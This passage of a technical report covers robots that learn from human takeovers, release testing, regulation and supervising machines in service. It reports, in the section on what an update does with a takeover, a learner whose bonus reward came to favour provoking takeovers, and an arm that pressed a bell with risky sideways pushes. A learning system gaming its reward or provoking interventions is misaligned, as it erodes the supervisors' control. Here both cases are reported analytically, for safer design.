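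Teegavarapu and colleagues examined what makes people take over from a robot while it learns. Eight participants, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks with HIL-SERL, producing 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps. The researchers scored the steps with a value function, a learned estimate of how close the robot is to success. People took over when the robot had stalled. For every participant, the robot's recent progress was worse just before a takeover than at other times. Its individual actions were about as good as usual.

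The protocol had participants intervene when they judged the robot to be failing or making too little progress, so the finding may partly reflect how they understood the job. Stalling also explains only some of the timing of takeovers. In held-out data, a rule based on recent progress flagged 61% of the takeover moments, but only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were takeovers. A rule that flagged moments at random, as often as takeovers occurred, scored about 8% on both measures.

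Supervisors who mainly notice stalling are likely to miss a machine that has learned the wrong behaviour but makes quick progress. The bin-picking arm that throws parts through the light beam never stalls. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real example, in which an arm had to press a bell. The arm earned one point for a successful press, but the operators also wanted it to come down from above, because a sideways push can tip the bell over. A policy trained without using the operators' corrections as a sign of their preferences moved quickly to make contact, often with sideways movements close to the surface. Supervisors therefore need a written list of behaviours that call for a takeover even when the task is going well. The worksheet's third column can serve as a first draft.

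### What the update does with a takeover

The simplest update trains the policy to copy the person's corrections. Sirius, the system that Liu and colleagues built, refines this by treating the moment of takeover as information too. If a person stepped in, the robot's last few actions were probably poor. Sirius sorts the recorded actions into four classes and gives each action a weight:

weight = share of the class wanted in training / share of the class in the data

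Training then minimises

loss = −(1/*b*) × the sum of weight × log π(*a* | *o*)

over batches of *b* recorded actions, where π(*a* | *o*) is the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded action *a* when it sees *o*. An action with a large weight pulls the policy strongly towards repeating it, and an action with weight zero has no effect.

Liu and colleagues raise human corrections to half of the training mixture. They give zero weight to the 15 robot actions before each takeover, because their operator took two seconds to react and the robot performed about 15 actions in that time. Demonstrations keep their original share, and the robot's other actions make up the rest. The table applies these shares to an invented collection of 10,000 actions.

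| Class | Actions | Share in the data | Share wanted | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Demonstrations | 2,000 | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Robot, ordinary | 7,000 | 70% | 30% | 0.43 |
| Robot, just before a takeover | 400 | 4% | 0% | 0 |
| Human corrections | 600 | 6% | 50% | 8.33 |

In one run from this collection, the arm packs a glass jar in 150 actions. At action 80 its fingers start to close too hard. The supervisor takes over at action 91, opens the fingers, closes them gently, and hands back control at action 121. Actions 76 to 90 get weight zero, which removes all of the hard squeeze and the four harmless actions before it. The robot's remaining 105 actions have a total weight of 45. The 30 human actions have a total weight of 250, so they make up a fifth of the run but carry 85% of the training weight.

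If a slower supervisor takes over at action 102, the zeroed stretch begins at action 87. Seven actions of hard squeezing then stay in the data as ordinary robot behaviour, and the policy learns to repeat them. An early takeover does less damage because it only throws away some good actions. The greater danger, shown in the last row of the table, is that a clumsy correction gets the same weight of 8.33 as a skilful one.

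In simulation, Liu and colleagues found that corrections worked best at a share of one half, and that removing the special treatment of any class made the policy worse. After three rounds of use and retraining, Sirius outperformed the best earlier method of its kind by 8% in simulation and 27% on a real arm. However, only one operator supervised each task, and each method was trained only once for the real arm.

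HIL-SERL uses the corrections differently. It trains a second network, the critic, to predict the total reward that will follow an action. Leaving out a term that encourages variety, the critic's target for each recorded step is

target = reward now + γ × predicted reward from the next step on

where γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Training then shifts the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts more. A correction that leads to success raises the predictions along its path, and a correction that leads nowhere does not, so the policy is under less pressure to copy poor ones.

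According to Johannsmeier and Narang, each correction goes into both the store that starts with the demonstrations and the store of the robot's own experience, and each update draws equally from the two. If the first store holds 4,000 steps and the second 40,000, training uses each correction step about 11 times as often as a step the robot took by itself.

Teegavarapu and colleagues added a small bonus reward to every step under human control, to draw the learner towards the places where people had guided it. With a single critic, the bonus spread backwards through the formula above. The critic began to assign higher value to the moments before a takeover because a bonus followed them, so training reinforced the behaviour that had made the person step in. In a toy navigation task, the learner made no progress towards its goal. To keep the bonus from spreading, they trained one critic on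 the task reward alone and used its predictions for everything beyond the current step. A team that rewards takeovers in any form should check whether the machine has started to provoke them.

### How good the corrections are

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured the quality of their eight participants' corrections. The main measure compares the estimated number of steps to the goal after the person's action with the number after the best available action. A perfect action scores 1, and worse actions score higher. Human demonstrations averaged 1.91 and corrections 3.16. During 83% of takeovers the robot approached the goal more slowly than an expert policy would have, and during 30% it moved further away.

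The most informative comparison is between the human's action and the robot action it replaced. The human's action was better in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant, so one participant's corrections were better only slightly more than half the time.

These figures probably understate what people contribute. The scores came from a value function learned by a simulated expert policy, so a person who grasps the object from the other side may score badly even if the plan would work. The average of 3.16 is also sensitive to moments near the goal, since four wasted steps triple the measure when two steps remain but raise it only to 1.04 when a hundred remain. Human help does matter, since a robot arm that Lin and colleagues trained without any assistance never succeeded at either of their two tasks, moving a ring and folding a towel. However, all eight participants already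 knew how to control a robot remotely, and newcomers might well do worse.

Good corrections are harder to make when the robot has a more complicated body. *ROVE* (2026), by researchers at XPENG Robotics and three universities, studied a humanoid with dexterous hands that learned to put bread in a toaster and to erase a whiteboard. One person watched and paused the robot. A second, wearing a headset and motion-capture equipment, matched their posture to the robot's and then took over. Even highly skilled operators hesitated or drew back a hand at first, while they adjusted to controlling a robot that was already close to failing. When the researchers trained the policy to copy everything the operators did, including these hesitations, as HG-DAgger does, it did worse on both tasks than the initial policy, which had been trained only on demonstrations.

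To fix this, they divided each recording into the robot's own run, the operator's period of adjustment, and the recovery. They placed a large penalty at the end of the adjustment, trained a value function on the result, and used it to mark the movements that had advanced the task. Over three rounds of collecting data and training, the success rate rose from 45% to 80% on the whiteboard task and from 56.7% to 86.7% on the toaster task. This evidence is limited to two tasks on one humanoid, but the failure of plain copying agrees with the simulated study.

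How supervisors are told to correct a robot also affects how well it learns. Mo and colleagues studied an arm learning to move a sandbag, and compared corrections that brought it back near the path it should have taken with corrections that only moved it away from danger. With the second kind, the success rate of a method that partly imitates corrections dropped from 66% to 30%. Their own method, which learns that the person's action was preferable to the robot's without having to match it, dropped from 68% to 52%. Moving the arm away from danger is still the right response in an emergency, but those corrections make poor training data.

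If the person supervising a robot always steps in after a mistake, the recordings contain many examples of the robot backing off and trying again, and the policy may start to do this when nothing is wrong. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, counted these needless recoveries in successful runs. Policies trained on corrections made before the mistake showed roughly a tenth as many as policies trained on corrections made after it.

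### What supervision costs

The clearest measure of the supervisor's work comes from Lin and colleagues, who tested HIL-SERL on five tasks. The person controlled the arm for 54% of the training steps on average, from 39% for moving a ring to 77% for folding a towel, and had to watch during the rest. These percentages don't include putting the objects back, which the supervisor did by hand after every attempt in Teegavarapu and colleagues' experiments on real robots.

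Johannsmeier and Narang found that pushing the arm by hand instead of guiding it with a SpaceMouse cut the total number of interventions by 34% to 64%, while success hardly changed. Both conditions used the same controller. However, the sole operator knew which method was in use, and only one of the four tasks had repeated training runs. Guiding by hand also puts the person within the arm's reach, which may rule it out for heavy machines.

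Jiang and colleagues give the operator a headset that shows the gripper's planned path drawn in the real workspace, 1.5 seconds ahead and refreshed every half second. The operator holds a trigger to take over. The headset continues to show what the policy would do, so the operator can release the trigger when the plan looks right. Each plan the operator overrode is paired with the movement the robot made instead from the same position, and training teaches the policy to prefer that movement to the plan.

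With five correction episodes per condition, average success was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger without the headset. The comparison changes both the timing of the corrections and the training method, so Jiang and colleagues also tested the combinations, with 25 trials each:

| Task | Copying: late / previewed / mixed corrections | Learning from pairs: late / previewed / mixed corrections |
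| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up a banana | 56% / 56% / 60% | 48% / 56% / 16% |
| Fold a towel | 48% / 40% / 52% | 36% / 68% / 20% |
| Cook a carrot | 24% / 28% / 36% | 24% / 52% / 0% |
| Put a lemon in a drawer | 20% / 36% / 60% | 16% / 40% / 12% |

The preview helped on all four tasks when the policy learned from pairs, but brought no consistent benefit when the policy copied the corrections. Mixing the two kinds of correction gave the best results for copying and the worst for pairs, so a team needs to know how it will train on corrections before choosing how to collect them. The 1.5-second preview is also shorter than the two-second reaction time Liu and colleagues observed, although the operators and tasks differed. It helps a supervisor respond earlier to slow mistakes, but is much less useful for sudden ones.

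Lin and colleagues give most of the supervisor's work to a program. This intervention agent repeatedly chooses between letting the learner act, steering the robot's arm back to a demonstrated path, and running a task-specific routine built from simple movements. It learns from experience which choice works best, with a small penalty each time it helps. At regular intervals it must let the learner act alone, because good assistance would otherwise hide how much the learner could do unaided. A person stays ready to take over for safety.

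Human control fell to 0.77% of steps, and average success was 89.67%, compared with 83.67% for HIL-SERL. The robot was still under some form of intervention for 56% of the steps, about as much as with HIL-SERL. On the ring task, the learner's share of control grew from 36% to 91% during training.

The 0.77% also leaves out other labour. Someone has to supply the task-specific routine and a way of locating the objects. When Lin and colleagues removed the routine, success fell to zero on both tasks they tried. Someone also has to watch the machine for the human backstop to work. An automatic helper can also make mistakes. In an earlier system from the same comparison, the gripper closed on empty air. The program then returned the arm to the demonstrated path without checking whether it held the ring, and the arm carried nothing to the target.

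### Setting the rules for a supervisor

The takeover rule should list the faults that require the supervisor to step in, and it has to cover more than stalling. For the bin-picking arm, the supervisor might take over if the arm makes no progress for five seconds, a part leaves the fingers above belt height, or the hand presses against a bin wall. Requests for help from the machine can add to these conditions, but should replace them only for faults that the machine has been shown to recognise.

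The team also has to decide what happens when the supervisor lets go of the control. On industrial machines, a hold-to-run switch permits motion only while a person holds it. In Jiang and colleagues' system, releasing the headset trigger immediately returns control to the policy. This is convenient for collecting data, but the policy also resumes if the supervisor stumbles or drops the controller. An arm with enough force to hurt someone needs a separate hold-to-run switch for all motion, whether the person or the policy is in control. For a drone in flight, letting go should trigger a controlled landing instead.

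The share of time a robot spends under human control limits how many robots one person can supervise. In the experiments above, each person supervised one robot, and the humanoid needed two people. When Teegavarapu and colleagues trained a two-armed robot to put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket, the person was in control for 18% of the steps. If one person supervised three such robots and their needs arose independently, at least two would need help at the same moment about 9% of the time. At HIL-SERL's average of 54%, two robots would both need help 29% of the time. Each robot must therefore be able to wait safely. Nobody can watch three robots closely at once, so a person supervising more than one also depends on the robots to signal trouble. Early training needs more help than these averages suggest, so a team could start with one robot per person and add others only as takeovers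 become rare.

Some recorded actions should be kept out of the training data. Evidence supports excluding the robot's last actions before a takeover, the seconds when the operator is still getting oriented, and movements that only pulled the arm out of danger. Corrections made for a temporary reason, such as slowing down for a colleague with a broom, should also be excluded unless the machine can sense the reason. The supervisor can mark these with a button at the time, or from the video at the end of the shift. If storage is limited, runs without any takeover can be deleted first. Liu and colleagues kept only 500 runs, as little as 15% of the total, by discarding those with the fewest interventions, and their policy matched or outperformed one trained on all the runs. The excluded stretches are worth keeping in a separate archive because each one records a situation in which the policy failed,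 which the team can recreate as a test for the next version.

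## Testing a learned behaviour before release and before each update

A policy must pass a series of tests and approvals, called the release gate, before anyone installs it on machines in service. These include tests built from the archived failures.

### The gate, step by step

To release a new policy for the jar-packing arm, a team first freezes it by stopping all training and storing a single copy. The arm's behaviour also depends on the camera settings, the speed limits, the type of gripper and the program that prepares the pictures, so the team fixes these as well. For every file, it records a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the team wants to replay a run exactly, it also stores the starting value of the policy's random number generator.

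The team then scores the policy on held-out recordings. These should come from days, operators and preferably machines that contributed nothing to the training data, because a random split of the same sessions would put very similar recordings in both the training and test sets. If the policy scores poorly, the team can stop before doing live runs. A good score justifies only moving on to live runs, since a policy that has learned a wrong rule, such as "grip according to the tray", can still score well on recordings.

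In the live runs, testers change one suspected cue at a time. For example, they put the same glass jar on a white tray and then on a grey one, keeping the lighting, camera and starting position the same. If the grip is firmer on the grey tray every time, the tray is affecting it. If a cue varies by degree, testers need to try several settings. Sagar, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *RoboMD*, tested a policy that had learned to pick up a cube under normal lighting. It failed at the two brightest of five red-light settings and succeeded at the other three, so a tester who tried only a dim red light would have missed the failures.

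Changing one cue at a time misses failures that occur only when several cues change together. Ten cues with three settings each give 59,049 combinations, and testing each once on the arm would take 41 days at a minute per run. A program therefore searches for failures in simulation, where runs are quick and harmless.

The team repeats the simulated failures on a real arm, at reduced speed and behind a fence. Some will not recur because they came from errors in the simulator. The team should also repeat a sample of the simulated successes, because a simulator that makes the task too easy will hide failures. Yang and colleagues call for coordinated validation of hardware, software, control policies and human-robot interaction, in both simulated and real conditions.

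People then decide which failures block the release, which the team can handle by narrowing the operating domain (the places, speeds and conditions in which the machine may run), and which are tolerable. Finally, a named person signs a record of the fingerprints, the conditions tested, the known failures and the reasons for accepting them. Whenever the team retrains the policy, it has a new policy and starts again from the freeze. Any failures it used for retraining are now training data, so it needs new test cases to replace them.

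The signed record can be a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outline one for machines that learn by trial and error. It must show that the machine is safe in its present configuration, that it can change its behaviour without creating new hazards, and that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. Freezing the policy removes most of the work of showing that behaviour changes are safe, because learning no longer changes the machine's behaviour between releases.

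### Software finds the failures, people decide which matter

In *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024) present an auditing tool that writes a short report of common failures for a person to judge. They tested it on image classifiers, text summarisers and an image generator, none of which controls a physical machine.

The search program learns by trial and error which alterations most disrupt the model under test. It alters an input, for instance by rotating or darkening a picture, and earns a reward when the model gives a wrong answer. For classifiers, the reward is larger if the model was confident in that answer. The program can start with large jumps across the whole range of alterations, then take small steps around an area that an engineer wants to examine.

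In the classifier experiment, the program could combine rotation, darkness and colour saturation in 125 ways. The table compares the number of failures the program found with the best result from five simpler strategies, including random search.

| Model | Task | Learned search | Best simpler search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Classifying pictures | 499 | 44 |
| ResNet50 | Classifying pictures | 153 | 22 |
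| EfficientNetV2 | Classifying pictures | 109 | 22 |
| BART | Summarising text | 109 | 42 |
| T5 | Summarising text | 83 | 35 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generating pictures | 85 | 31 |

A person then looks at a map of the failures, opens examples, and chooses which kinds to reduce, typically making one to four such choices. The paper describes a self-driving car whose object detector fails equally often in rain and in snow. If the car will work in a tropical city, the person can ignore the failures in snow and have the team fix those in rain. The program has no information about where the car will drive or how serious a failure there would be.

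People had a larger role with the image generator, guiding the search with 1,000 ratings of bias and picture quality. An automatic measure of how well each picture matched its prompt led to a similar search policy, so software could do some of the rating. A person still chose which failure to fix. People also limit the search, because the program tries only the alterations they give it. A search that only rotates, darkens and recolours images would miss a classifier's failure when the lens fogs up. For a robot, the worksheet of possible wrong lessons is a good source of alterations.

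RoboMD applies the idea to robot arms, where running every trial physically would be slow and risky. The team first runs the arm under a limited set of variations, such as different objects or lighting, and labels each run as a success or a failure. A neural network learns to arrange these runs on a kind of map, with runs that had the same outcome close together. The search program then explores the map without further robot runs. It is rewarded for reaching places near known failures and penalised for repeating itself or straying far from any known run.

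In simulation, the researchers gave the program 500 pairs of conditions, one that had led to success and one that had led to failure, and checked whether it ranked the failing condition as riskier. It was right 80.7% of the time on average over three tasks. GPT-4o with five worked examples, the best general-purpose model they compared, was right 54.3% of the time, which is close to guessing. On 21 kinds of variation new to the program, its accuracy ranged from 61% to 80% over four tasks. On a physical UR5e arm, it ranked four objects in the correct order of difficulty, including bread, which was new to it. This is encouraging, but a single ranking of four objects is very little evidence of how well the program works on real robots.

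Retraining a lifting policy on the highest-ranked failures also raised its accuracy from 67.91% to 92.83%, using 1.3 gigabytes of data. Retraining on all the known failures used 9 gigabytes and raised accuracy to only 85.48%.

RoboMD also gives each policy a "failure severity index", which multiplies the probability of each failure by a weight that also depends on probability. The index does not measure harm, so frequently dropping a sponge counts for more than rarely hitting someone on the head. People have to account for harm themselves, and a single combined score is a poor way to do it. Kolhar (2026), in *We know how to build smarter robots*, criticises the usual method in robotics and car software, which rates severity, frequency and difficulty of detection from 1 to 10 and multiplies the three. A catastrophic failure that is rare and easy to detect (10 × 1 × 1) gets the same score as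 a trivial one that is rare and hard to detect (1 × 1 × 10). Kolhar, a test engineer at the humanoid robot maker Figure AI who was writing in his own name, recommends methods that keep more of the context. A simple improvement is to judge severity first and require a named person to approve any failure that could injure someone, however rare it is.

Judgements of what is tolerable also go out of date. Senanayake told Semiconductor Engineering that something acceptable today may not be acceptable in five years. Testers should therefore record why they accepted each failure, so that a later reviewer can reconsider the decision.

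### What a clean test proves

To estimate how often the machine will fail in service, the team needs a separate set of trials drawn at random from the conditions in which it will operate. The search for failures focuses on difficult conditions by design, so neither the number of failures it finds nor the share of its trials that fail is an estimate of that rate.

Suppose the policy fails in a fraction *p* of such trials, and the trials are independent. The chance that *n* trials in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

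(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were at or above this limit, a clean result would happen at most one time in 20.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Running time at one trial per minute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 29 | half an hour |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 21 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 5.7 years |

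A factory can run 2,995 trials of packing a jar, but the result may not be very reassuring. If 100 arms each pack 2,000 jars a day, a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 still means nearly 200 failures a day. That could be acceptable if the failure is a badly placed jar, but not if an arm hits someone. For rare and serious harms, testing the whole machine can't supply enough evidence by itself, so the team needs other evidence, such as analysis and separate testing of a mechanical force limit.

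Requiring a test with no failures can also reject good policies. A policy that fails once in 10,000 runs is ten times better than the target of 1 in 1,000, yet it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 2,995 trials. The team could plan a test that allows one failure, which takes about 4,740 trials for the same limit, but it has to choose that plan before testing starts. If it makes a small change after each failure and tests again until a version passes, the 95% confidence figure no longer holds. If ten versions each fail once in 1,000 runs, there is a 40% chance that at least one of them passes the 2,995-trial test.

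Independence between trials is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose the team arranges 30 scenes and runs each one 100 times, 3,000 trials in all. If failures depend mainly on the scene, the repeat runs add little, and the team has in effect tested 30 cases. Thirty cases without a failure show only that fewer than about 10% of scenes cause failures. The team would learn more by varying the jars, positions and lighting for each trial.

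### When the evidence stops applying

The calculation applies only to the policy and the mix of conditions that were tested. Suppose low sun shines into the camera in 1% of the trials. A set of 2,995 trials without a failure then includes about 30 with low sun, too few to rule out a failure rate of nearly 10% in that light. If the factory later moves the arm next to a west-facing window and low sun affects a fifth of its work, the overall failure rate could be almost 2%, even though the original test was sound and the policy has not changed.

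Bragg and Habli argue more generally that a safety case depends on predictions about how the system will behave and what it will encounter, and that people have to revisit the case when those predictions stop holding. The team should therefore record the mix of conditions each test is based on and set a threshold for retesting, such as low sun in more than 2% of the arm's work.

Updating the policy weakens the evidence more, even if the update is small. A neural network stores all its skills in the same set of numbers. Training on a new kind of jar changes those numbers to reduce errors on that jar, and if the training data contain no old jars, nothing in the training counteracts damage to the old skills. Researchers call this loss of old skills catastrophic forgetting. Larsen, Ali and colleagues, in *Robotic Safe Adaptation In Unprecedented Situations*, warn that it can significantly worsen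 a model's performance unless developers take countermeasures. A common countermeasure is to mix old recordings into the new training data, but the team still has to test whether it worked.

An update that repairs one fault can make another more prominent. When Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake retrained the BART summariser on its most frequent failure, texts with a randomly deleted word, texts with a randomly repeated word became the most frequent failure instead. In the EfficientNet classifier, the new failure peaks were lower than the one they replaced. The researchers acknowledge that reducing one kind of failure may increase another, so they recommend repeating the search after each repair. These results from image and text models do not show how often this happens in robots, but the failed scrubbing run with Pi0.5 also did collateral damage.

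A test of the new skill alone will not reveal such damage. If the arm packs 50 products, the team can test each one 20 times, for 1,000 trials in total. This catches large losses but often misses small ones. If the update lowered success on one product from nearly 100% to 90%, there would still be a 12% chance that all 20 runs would succeed. If it lowered success to 95%, the chance would be 36%. Products whose failure could hurt somebody need more runs than the rest.

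Comparing the old and new policies helps the team choose which situations to run live. The team can feed both policies the same 100,000 recorded pictures and find the moments when their commands differ most. A large difference may be an improvement or a fault, so someone has to look at it and run the situation live. Small differences don't prove the new policy is safe, because in a live run each policy's actions affect which pictures it receives next.

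These repeated tests take time and money, particularly if an outside body also has to certify each version. Larsen and colleagues, who describe the RoboSAPIENS research project, want robots to do some of this testing themselves. In one planned use, a robot taking apart a laptop meets a screw that will not turn. It would plan a change, such as a different tool or more force, and test the plan in simulation before carrying it out. The project began in 2024, and the paper presents a design with few results so far.

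Kolhar splits the testing of a robot that learns from people's corrections into two questions: whether the robot recognises when it does not know what to do, and whether a correction changes the policy safely and accurately. A team can test the second by giving a set of known corrections to a copy of the policy and then rerunning the old tests. If the policy changes continually in service, passing this test once is little evidence that later updates will also be safe and accurate.

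### What makes a second check independent

Teams often add a second check in case the first one misses something. Suppose each check misses 10% of faults. If they miss faults independently, only 1% get past both. If the second check misses exactly the same faults as the first, 10% still get through. Most pairs of checks fall somewhere in between.

Andrew Johnson of Imagination Technologies told Semiconductor Engineering that training data should be independent from test data, because a test adds no value if the two are directly coupled. Keeping them in different files does not make them independent enough. If the same operator recorded both sets in the same room, both may lack examples of bare hands in the bin or jars on the wrong tray.

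Two checks that rely on the same sensor can also fail together. Larsen and colleagues propose testing each planned change before the robot makes it, then having a separate monitor check the robot's assumptions as it runs. But they acknowledge that wrong sensor data would still give the robot a wrong picture of its surroundings. A dirty camera can cause errors in the policy, the success detector and the safety monitor at the same time. A force sensor in the fingers or a light curtain across the entrance to the work area can also fail, but rarely for the same reason as the camera.

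Using the same tool for training and testing causes a similar problem. If the team trained the policy in a simulator where jars never slip, a search in that simulator will not find a slipping jar, however many runs it makes. Testing in a different simulator or on hardware helps. Johnson also asks whether a test tool can be trusted to detect errors and avoid false alarms, so the tool needs testing too.

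The engineer who wrote the reward is likely to interpret an odd result in a way that fits the original plan, and a second reviewer who has seen a colleague's approval may look less carefully. Reviewers should record their judgements separately before comparing them. An outsider shares fewer of the team's assumptions but knows less about where to look for faults. In the interviews about data leakage at one car maker, only the people close to the data had noticed the leakage. The outsider should therefore write some tests first, then read the team's worksheet and talk to the people who recorded the demonstrations.

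A team can measure the overlap by planting faults. It might prepare 50 policies with known defects, such as a reliance on tray colour or a grip that opens late, and run both checks without revealing which defects are present. If each check misses five policies and the misses are independent, the checks would have an average of 0.5 missed policies in common. If they have three in common, they probably share a blind spot, and examining those three policies may show whether it comes from the data, the sensors or the tools. Because the team can plant only faults that someone has thought of, the test is likely to underestimate how often both checks miss unforeseen ones.

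### What the rules require in late 2026

The main legal question for a learned policy is whether it may change after approval. The EU's AI Act allows this under conditions. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, override their output and stop them. Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning after release to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into the training data. A picking robot that trains on its own record of "successful" grasps could create such a loop if the success detector is wrong. Under Article 43, a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider specified at the first assessment.

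These duties do not apply yet because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI inside products covered by certain EU safety laws, including medical devices.

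But most of the machines in this report fall outside these articles. Cars and aircraft already had their own rules, and most of the AI Act does not apply to them directly. The Omnibus moved machinery into the same group. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that legislators wanted to avoid overlaps between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object to the move on behalf of the European Trade Union Confederation. The European Commission has until August 2028 to write AI requirements into the machinery rules. Until then, manufacturers can follow standards developed for the AI Act, but Ståhl and Romani say a standard cannot create a protection that the law does not guarantee. They describe an imaginary forklift whose AI fails to recognise a person and does not brake. The forklift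 leaves no record to show whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault.

The Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, includes rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Ståhl and Romani say that the Regulation contains no equivalent AI-specific obligations, which is fair for data governance and quality management but not for self-evolving behaviour. The manufacturer's risk assessment must cover how the machine's behaviour is meant to evolve. The manufacturer also sets the limits of the safety functions, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazard, even while the machine is learning. If a self-evolving component performs a safety function, such as detecting people, an outside body must assess it. The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether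 a policy that has stopped learning counts.

The older Machinery Directive applies until January. Larsen and colleagues read the machinery rules as forbidding any robot with a learned element in its control system, and consider this too strict. But Siemens has run a learned policy on its factory floor in Erlangen, so the rules seem to be less restrictive in practice.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device in advance. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with the device. Under the FDA's guidance of December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, the method for making and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. It can include changes that the software makes automatically. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, but significant changes outside the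 plan still need one.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) takes the most restrictive position of the four. Its 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only models that learn offline and are fixed at the time of approval. An aircraft maker can improve a model later, but must treat the new version as a change to the design.

| Rules | Must the policy be frozen in service? | Can a regulator or assessor accept changes in advance? |
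| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (not directly for machinery, cars or aircraft) | No, but developers must control feedback loops | Yes, if the provider specified them at the first assessment |
| EU Machinery Regulation | No, but learning must not change safety settings in a hazardous way | It has no general procedure for this, but the risk assessment must cover planned evolution |
| FDA change control plans for medical devices | No | Yes, within the authorised plan |
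| EASA guidance of 2024 | Yes | No provision for online learning |

A manufacturer of factory robots can borrow the FDA's method even though no regulator requires it. For the jar-packing arm, the plan might allow retraining for new glass or plastic jars of up to 2 kilograms, with the same gripper and camera. It would specify the training data, 299 trials without a failure for each new jar, repeat tests on all the old jars, and a way to restore the previous version within an hour. A metal jar, a stronger gripper or any learning during a shift would fall outside the plan, and the policy would have to go through the full release process again.

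## Watching the machine in service and correcting faults found there

A policy that passes the release gate can still have rare faults, and it will meet conditions that nobody tested, so people have to keep watching the machine in service. Most of the public evidence on how well this works concerns self-driving cars, because American regulators publish manufacturers' defect reports and some of their own letters. A company that runs such cars can put a safety driver on board, have remote staff respond to queries the cars send, or review logs and outside complaints afterwards.

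| Arrangement | What the person sees | Time to act | Wrong lessons the person can catch | Wrong lessons the person is likely to miss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety driver on board | The road and the car's movements | Usually a few seconds | Visible mistakes that take several seconds to develop | Sudden mistakes, and rare ones that come after hours of good driving |
| Remote assistance on request | Camera pictures and the car's question | As long as the car can safely wait | Mistakes in situations where the car registers doubt | Mistakes the car makes with high confidence |
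| Review of logs and complaints | Recordings and counts from the whole fleet | Days to months, after the event | Patterns across many trips | Mistakes that neither the logs nor any outsider recorded |

Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and has its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. Suppose a car has learned to treat a stopped school bus as a parked van and drive round it. An attentive safety driver who sees the bus from 80 metres away at 30 mph has about six seconds to brake. The car does not alert a remote assistant, because it classifies the bus as a van with high confidence. An analyst who searches the logs for school buses will not find the event, because the car recorded the bus as a van. But a camera on the bus records the car going past.

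Log review is better at finding faults that look harmless one at a time. If an arm drops 2% of parts from red bins and 0.5% from blue ones, nobody watching a single shift is likely to notice, but a count of drops by bin colour over a month will show the difference. The accidental cues on the team's worksheet are good categories to count by.

In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives the car information or advice, but the car keeps control of the steering and brakes. Such help cannot prevent a collision that develops in a second or two. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car had been travelling at 17 mph and braked before the impact, and the child reported minor injuries. According to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, a remote agent in Michigan called emergency services after the collision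 and later directed the car to the kerb.

### Why it is hard to watch a machine that mostly works

Norman Mackworth studied lapses of attention for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing signals late in their watches. In *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), he had volunteers watch a pointer move round a blank dial in steps, one a second, for two hours. The pointer made a double step twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, and the volunteers had to press a key each time. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each later one.

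Automation complacency, the habit of checking a machine less closely because it usually works, is a related problem. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh measured it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Their volunteers steered and managed fuel by hand in a simulated cockpit while an automatic system dealt with engine faults, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. Volunteers whose system had constant reliability caught 33% of the missed faults, while those whose system alternated between high and low reliability caught 82%. When watching the engine was their only task, people did well with either kind of system.

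A safety driver with no other task should therefore do better than the cockpit volunteers, but looking at the road is not enough. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues had drivers on a test track supervise a car that drove itself well for half an hour and then failed to avoid a stationary car or a bag in its lane. The researchers had explained the car's limits, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel. Even so, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) hit the object while looking at it, so a camera tracking their eyes would not have raised an alarm. Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers also have to understand that they need to act.

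Mackworth's volunteers had a signal every two and a half minutes on average, but a safety driver waits much longer. If a test car averages 25 mph and makes one mistake that needs a takeover every 10,000 miles, the driver will see one such mistake every 400 hours on average, or about every ten working weeks. The supervisor of an arm in training takes over many times a day and so gets constant practice. The laboratory miss rates do not carry over to cars, since a double step is much harder to spot than a truck. The direction of the effect is still a problem for anyone who relies on a safety driver, because as the car improves, its driver gets less practice and has more reason to relax.

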